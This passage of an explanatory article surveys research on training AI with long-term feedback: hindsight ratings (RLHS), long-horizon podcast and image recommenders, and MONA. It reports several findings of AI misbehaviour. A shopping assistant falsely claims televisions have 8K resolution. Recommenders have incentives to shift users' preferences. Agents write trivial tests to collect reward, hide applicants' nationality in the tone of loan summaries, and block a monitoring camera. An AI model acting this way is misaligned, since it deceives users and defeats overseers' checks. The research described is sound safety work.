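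One assistant was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the judge had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers and judges in training, and each training set had 10,000 comparisons.

A small assistant trained on immediate ratings with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. When the assistant was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

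In one example, the first assistant said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, while the second correctly told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people, with 100 using each. These assistants used a different base model and training algorithm. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers then chose whether to keep the purchase.

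| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings but clearly different second ratings, so a company that collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more useful assistant.

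The shop is an easy case for hindsight because one fact determines whether the purchase was good, and the participants learned it within minutes. They were also shopping to meet requirements the researchers gave them, so their regret may not match what people feel after wasting their own money. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold in several stages.

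They also prove that if the judge sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two answers by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference, where γ is the user's discount factor. If γ is 0.99 per day, a judge who sees 60 days could still miss up to 54% of that difference. Reducing this to 1% would take 458 days.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small assistant's own model predicted the consequences, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71. Liang and colleagues argue that this works because the prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. For example, claiming that a television has 8K resolution can change the customer's expectations without changing the simulated television.

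The newer *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses real hindsight, but only from the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no and then has to repeat the instruction, the model recalculates how likely each word of its first answer was, this time with the complaint in its context. Training treats the words that became less likely as mistakes and makes them rarer. This can catch an ignored instruction, but a customer who believes a false claim about a television will probably just thank the assistant, and that reply won't reveal the error.

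### Recommending podcasts that people return to

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people in an app, have a similar problem. A designer can reward them for clicks, but people often click on things they soon abandon. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify that chooses recommendations based on their expected effects over the next 60 days.

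The existing system recommended whichever new show the user was most likely to try. The new one scored each show by

(chance of a first listen) × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying one show and would return to it on one later day. They have a 6% chance of trying another, but would return to it on five later days. The old system recommends the first show, while the new one scores the shows 0.20 and 0.36 and recommends the second.

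Spotify compared the two systems in a one-week test in twelve markets. Each user saw one recommendation on the home screen, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every system in the test picked the same show. Among the rest, the new system led to fewer first listens, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days.

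The 81% figure covers only the recommended show, but a second test measured all podcast listening. For nine weeks, the new system ranked a row of recommendations near the top of the home screen. By the eighth week, users' total podcast listening time was 1.7% higher. This is a substantial effect for changing one row in an app, though it doesn't show whether people listened to less music. The benefit took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have underestimated it.

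A user's total listening over the next 60 days is a noisy reward for a single recommendation, because one recommendation has a tiny effect on that total and people's listening varies a great deal for other reasons. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They instead count only later listening to the recommended show, and they estimate the chance of a first listen separately from the listening that follows, using different data for each. In their offline experiments, this combination needed up to 120,000 times less data than more generic methods.

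Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, uses rewards that arrive sooner. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted whether people would come back. They added credit for some of this behaviour to the existing reward for immediate engagement. One new term rewarded downloads and screenshots later in the visit. In three- to four-week tests on 1.5% of traffic, that term raised the number of visits with meaningful activity by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

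Another term penalised images that people opened and closed within a second. The overall figures improved at first, but over a longer period less active users engaged less and came back less often. These users tend to decide faster, so the rule had penalised some images that interested them. Lowering the limit to half a second for these users fixed the problem.

Both companies measured how much people used the app, which doesn't show whether it did them any good, since someone can return to an app every day and wish they didn't. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that recommenders' long-term measures mostly reflect value to the platform.

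Denton and colleagues want developers of chat assistants to measure long-term well-being, but they acknowledge that this is difficult. One harm they discuss is a gradual loss of skill, which a year-long study found among cancer specialists who used AI. No single answer causes such a loss, so a judge who sees the consequences of only one conversation would miss it. Researchers can follow people for months, but they must separate the assistant's influence from everything else in those people's lives.

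### When looking further ahead makes things worse

A more serious objection is that an agent rewarded for long-term results may learn to change the user. For example, a video app might earn a point for every minute someone watches. If it shows a user varied videos, they watch for 30 minutes a day. If it shows them angry political videos instead, they watch for only 18 minutes a day at first, but after ten days their tastes change and they watch for 48.

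An agent that maximises only today's reward shows varied videos. Over 60 days, varied videos earn 1,800 points and angry ones earn 2,580, and the angry ones are ahead from the 17th day. In the dive and walk example, a longer horizon led the agent to the behaviour the designer wanted, but here it leads the agent away from it.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) shows formally that an agent trained to maximise long-term engagement can have an incentive to influence users' opinions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) similarly argues that recommenders can have an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposes penalising shifts that go beyond a safe range, such as the shifts that would have happened without the recommender, and this worked in simulation.

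Evidence from real apps is harder to get. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that platforms became interested in long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, and warns that slow, subtle influence could go unnoticed. Even if researchers detect a change in people's views, they have to decide whether it was harmful. Denton and colleagues raise the related problem of paternalism, since a developer who overrides what users want now needs another standard of what is good for them, and people disagree about that.

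Spotify's recommender is less able to steer users in this way than the imaginary video app. Its score for a show takes the user's tastes as given and leaves out any effect on their other listening. But the recommender is designed to encourage habits, and its score doesn't distinguish habits that users value from those they would like to break.

### Planning only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose shortening the agent's horizon on purpose. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent maximises its current reward plus its discounted future rewards. A MONA agent maximises only

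current reward + approval

The approval comes from an overseer, who may be a person or another model, and reflects how useful the overseer predicts the action will be later. The overseer must give this approval before seeing what happens.

With a discount factor of 0 and no added approval, the diving robot would choose to dive, because the dive earns 3 on its first step and the walk earns 0.5. An overseer who knows that the dive ends on the floor could correct this by giving walking at least 2.5 points more approval than diving.

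Approval and potential-based shaping both give early credit for useful steps. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even when that policy is an exploit, whereas MONA is meant to change it. MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to exploit the reward.

In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The second depended on how many of those tests the code passed. The table gives invented rewards for two ways of writing the tests.

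| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct but trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary agent maximises total reward, so we would expect it to write trivial tests. A MONA agent gets a reward of 1 for writing the tests whether or not they are trivial, so it has no incentive to make them easy.

Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced very simple tests, such as sets in which every correct answer was the same, and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA's agents earned less training reward, but their code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in the horizon.

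MONA removed the agent's incentive to write bad tests but gave it no incentive to write thorough ones. The thorough tests seem to have come from the model's existing habits. If those habits had been worse, the overseer would have had to reward test coverage as well. The agent could still cheat in a single step by writing code that listed the expected answers.

### How far the judge looks and how far the agent plans

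RLHS gives the judge more information about the future, while MONA stops the agent from planning for future rewards. A designer can set the two separately, so the methods are compatible even though they seem opposed.

| Training | What each reward takes into account | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | How the answer looks now | One answer |
| RLHS | Simulated consequences | One conversation |
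| The imaginary video app | Minutes watched that day | All 60 days |
| Test-writing, ordinary training | The current step | Both steps together |
| Test-writing, MONA | The current step, plus any approval | One step |

The first row shows why MONA wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI describes rating each response to a prompt, so a flattering answer could earn its reward immediately, without any plan. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy. Only a better-informed judge would help. In the video app and the test-writing task, by contrast, the agent gains by using one step to make a later reward easier to get, and a shorter horizon removes that gain.

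Giving the judge more information can bring the problem back if that information comes from the results of the agent's own actions. Farquhar and colleagues found this with simulated loan applications. An agent had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve the loan. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

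MONA prevented this when the overseer judged the summary itself. In another version, a separate, fixed model made the loan decision, and the overseer approved the summary if that decision was correct. The agent then went back to hiding nationality in the tone, although it was still optimising only one step, because the overseer rewarded summaries that led to correct decisions without understanding why they did.

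Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as a warning about hindsight feedback, including RLHS. The problem seems less worrying for the shop, where hindsight reveals whether a television has a certain feature, which the assistant can't change. It matters more when the agent can influence what the judge will see. If the judge asked users a month later whether they were happy with the advice, an assistant could earn a high reward by persuading them that they were.

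### What a short horizon costs

An overseer can approve only of plans that it understands, so a MONA agent may avoid good strategies as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the program not to play it. In Go this would weaken the program with no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. For tasks with a less reliable reward, the overseer can't easily tell a brilliant move from an exploit.

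For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and fix those systems' exploits. They proposed MONA for more capable systems, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Performance under immediate approval also depends on how good the overseer's predictions are. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designer wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera and push in two. The point for the second box would offset the penalty for 100 extra steps.

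When the overseer's predictions were perfect, an agent that planned one step ahead did the task properly, while one with a long horizon blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the predictions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. They still found a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the exploit, but they could check for the exploit directly, which a designer often can't.

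In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. The first two rows below come from the original project's published data, and the third is Heath's best result with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

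The learned overseer's 0% is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole is unlikely to manage a plan involving two. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. With more training, the agent might do much better, but it might also start blocking the camera once it was able to.
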